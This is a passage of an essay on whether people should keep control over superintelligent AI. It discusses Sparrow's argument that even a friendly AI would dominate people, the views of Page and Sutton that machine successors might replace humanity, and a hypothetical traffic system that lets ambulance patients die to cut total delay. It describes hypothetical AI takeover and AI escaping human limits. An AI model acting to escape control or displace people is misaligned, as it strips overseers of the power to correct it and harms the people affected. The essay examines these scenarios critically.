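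AI research is the hardest case. Amodei wrote that he doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive models without meaningful human supervision. Yet Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing says each version of Claude speeds up the development of the next, and that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. The Straits Times notes that Amodei didn't say where the limit should be.

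A handover can also happen without anyone deciding on it. In *The Silent Consensus*, an essay on OpenAI's website that gives his own views, Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, argues that competition alone could cause one, as in gradual disempowerment. Letting AI do tasks but not govern can't stop that process, because every company hands over only tasks.

Mowshowitz concludes that most AI leaders know a handover is unpopular and a poor solution but have nothing better. He knows of only one alternative that isn't at least as bad, which is not building superintelligence. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI proposes limiting how far AI exceeds people and raising the limit as safety methods improve. The company says that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control, and that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control.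 This goes further than most earlier statements by AI companies. But OpenAI proposes to judge how smart a model is largely by "perplexity", a measure of how well the model predicts text, which doesn't directly show whether people could stop it.

### Would a kind superintelligence leave people free?

In all the arguments so far, control matters as a way to get good outcomes. The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks people would lose something even if every outcome were good. His paper *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) starts from a 1970 remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who said that computers might one day get control and that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". Much research on AI risk aims to make us lucky in this sense. Sparrow argues that this research misses the point, because an AI that kept people as pets would still be their master, however kind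 it was.

He relies on an idea of freedom that the philosopher Philip Pettit calls republican, after the Roman republic. Pettit holds that a person is free only if nobody could stop her at will from doing what she wants. On a more familiar view, she is free as long as nobody actually stops her. Pettit says that one person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices that the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the person interfering to take account of the interests and opinions of those affected. A tenant whose landlord could evict her on a whim may live undisturbed for thirty years, but she will hesitate to complain about the damp. Pettit doesn't count a fair tax as domination, provided that taxpayers can challenge it and vote out the government that imposed it.

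Sparrow argues that a superintelligence could, by definition, defeat human attempts to limit it. (Wang also finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of something a thousand times more capable than they are.) It could therefore interfere in anyone's life at will, even if it were friendly enough to choose not to. Sparrow concludes that people would be unfree under even the kindest superintelligence, and that if there is a real risk of building one, research that might lead to it should stop. He adds that people would have reason to flatter the machine, much as employees flatter a boss who can fire them on a whim.

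Sparrow considers several replies. One is that a friendly AI would interfere with people only when this was in their interests. But a benevolent dictator would do the same, and his subjects are free only if they can resist him. Another is that an AI could ask people what they want and then carry it out, like a civil service under a parliament. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but people could not overthrow a superintelligence as they can a government that stops listening. A third is that designers might guarantee that the AI would never want to harm anyone. Sparrow thinks this is enough only if the AI is incapable of wanting to, and he doubts that anyone could build such a limit into a superintelligence. If someone did, any mistake in the machine's idea of human interests would also become permanent.

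The most effective reply uses Pettit's own test, under which power that people can contest or withdraw is not domination, however clever its holder. If a hospital's triage program ranks patients better than any nurse, but patients can appeal to a doctor and the hospital can cancel the contract, the program does not dominate anyone. Sparrow accepts that AI can often be a useful tool, so his argument applies only to systems that people can't stop. It gives another reason for the control measures described earlier, because they would matter even if the AI never made a mistake.

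| | People can contest or withdraw its power | People can't |
|---|---|---|
| **It gives their interests real weight** | The triage program with an appeal | A kind owner's pet |
| **It gives their interests little or no weight** | An annoying service that they can cancel | Hawking's ants |

Sparrow is less convincing on how much weight freedom should have. He allows that people might in some circumstances be right to agree to become AI's pet, though he calls this a threat, not a promise. Someone dying of a disease that only a superintelligence could cure might not see it as a threat. People already live under arbitrary power, including that of violent husbands and presidents with nuclear weapons. A superintelligence that protected them from all of these might leave them with one master instead of several, and it isn't obvious that they would be less free. Sparrow could answer that people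 have sometimes escaped from husbands and presidents, but might never be able to escape from a superintelligence.

### The life of a Labrador

Elon Musk has predicted for over a decade that superintelligence would leave people "like pet Labradors", and he repeated the prediction shortly before the November dispute. NDTV Profit interprets this as a warning about human standing, not a recommendation. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Altman rejected the prospect for himself and his children and said people should keep making decisions and inventing things.

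Comparing people to pets is gentler than comparing them to ants, since most people are fond of their dogs and spend money on them. But owners decide whether a dog may breed, whom it lives with and when it dies. Labradors are easy to live with because people bred them to be, which resembles Soares's suggestion that an AI might keep humans alive but alter them to suit itself. A pet's position also depends partly on its owner's convenience. Some dogs go to a shelter when their owners move to a building that doesn't allow dogs, even though the owners loved them.

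The metaphor has critics. Programmable Mutter's newsletter *Machine god metaphors eat your brain* mentions the prospect of people being "Corgi-ized", but argues that neither that future nor its cheerful opposite is convincing and that talk of "machine gods" throws away information policymakers need. Sparrow says he struggles to judge whether superintelligence is likely. If it never arrives, his argument won't apply, though people might still become dependent on lesser systems that a few companies own.

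### Are machine successors worth more than people?

Some people in AI think it might be good for machines to replace humanity. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, from the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes a New York Times account of an argument between Musk and the Google co-founder Larry Page. Page said that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. When Musk replied that humanity would then be doomed, Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital forms of life. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by reward), has asked an audience to imagine AIs taking over and killing everyone, and to consider whether this would be so bad. He said that humans succeeded earlier species and that it is arrogant to think our form should last for ever.

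Musk has since moved slightly closer to Page's view. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that he now thinks humanity could consider itself successful if it started a superintelligence that spreads beyond Earth, though he still worries about AI safety. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

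Sutton's point about earlier species is weak by itself, since extinctions aren't good just because they happen. A stronger version starts from the idea that a being matters because of what it can experience and value, whatever its species or material. Anyone who thinks an intelligent alien would matter probably agrees. Machines might have richer experiences than people, and there could be far more of them. If the resources that support one person could run 1,000 machine minds, each with a life as good as hers, then even a 1% chance that these minds were conscious would give an expected total of ten good lives, compared with her one. The argument doesn't require violence. People might have fewer children and leave the world to machines they thought of as descendants, as in Tegmark's "Descendants" scenario.

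Yudkowsky and Soares accept the starting point. They say they care about minds of every kind, including those that run on transistors, and that humanity should build superintelligence one day. But they disagree about what would happen if companies built it now. They think it might not be conscious, and that even if it were, it would be unlikely to want a universe full of flourishing minds. The example above favours the machines only if there is at least a 10% chance that the system would use the resources for such minds, and they think the chance is much lower. In a parable by Soares, an AI burns all life on Earth for fuel and fills the galaxies with elaborate puppet shows, with nobody there to watch. An AI that tolerated no rivals would also destroy any alien civilisations it reached. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity can wait until it knows how to build successors worth having, so it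 doesn't have to choose between rushing ahead and keeping the future human for ever.

This is a good reply to Page and Sutton, though it depends on the same uncertain claims about training as the rest of the book. Someone who expected AI to inherit human curiosity and affection from human writing would put the chance above 10%. But if Greenblatt is right that sparing people would take well under a billionth of the resources the machines could eventually reach, removing humanity would add almost nothing to the value of their future. The case for successors therefore supports creating new minds without giving much reason to get rid of the existing ones.

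Ball objects on different grounds. In a lecture at Harvard in October, he defended what he called "human chauvinism", according to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*. He argued that people are justified in keeping control of civilisation because they built it, even if AI systems join what remains a "human conversation". The Harvard Salient agrees with his conclusion but complains that he says little about what makes human life good. His argument may not need such an account. A brilliant lodger has no right to take over a duller owner's house, even if he would make better use of it. By the same reasoning, machines could be worth more than people and still have no right to displace them.

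### Better for whom?

Anyone who says that an AI "decides better" has to mean better for the people affected, or the lives it saves would be no reason to defer to it. Ball writes in his essay that people could gain enormously from a world run by machines if the machines held humans in "high intrinsic regard". In the formula for the five stances, that means a clearly positive w. A self-driving car can meet this condition without having feelings, because its makers gave injuries a heavy weight when they designed it.

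But an indifferent system can also have an excellent safety record. Suppose a city gives control of its traffic lights to a system whose only goal is to reduce total delay. Crashes block roads, so the system reduces them, and crash deaths fall from 100 a year to 60. Then it stops giving ambulances green lights, because doing so saves each ambulance 3 minutes but delays 2,000 drivers by a minute each. As a result, 15 more people a year die on the way to hospital.

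At 75 deaths, the city is still doing better than it did with human controllers, so the lives saved are a reason to keep the system rather than go back. But they don't justify accepting that it gives dying people no more weight than anyone else stuck in traffic, since a version that put ambulances first would save the other 15 as well. The city's engineers can make that change in an afternoon if they still control the system. They can't if the city permanently handed over control because of the first year's figures, and nobody could have told from those figures whether the system gave any weight to the people in the ambulances.
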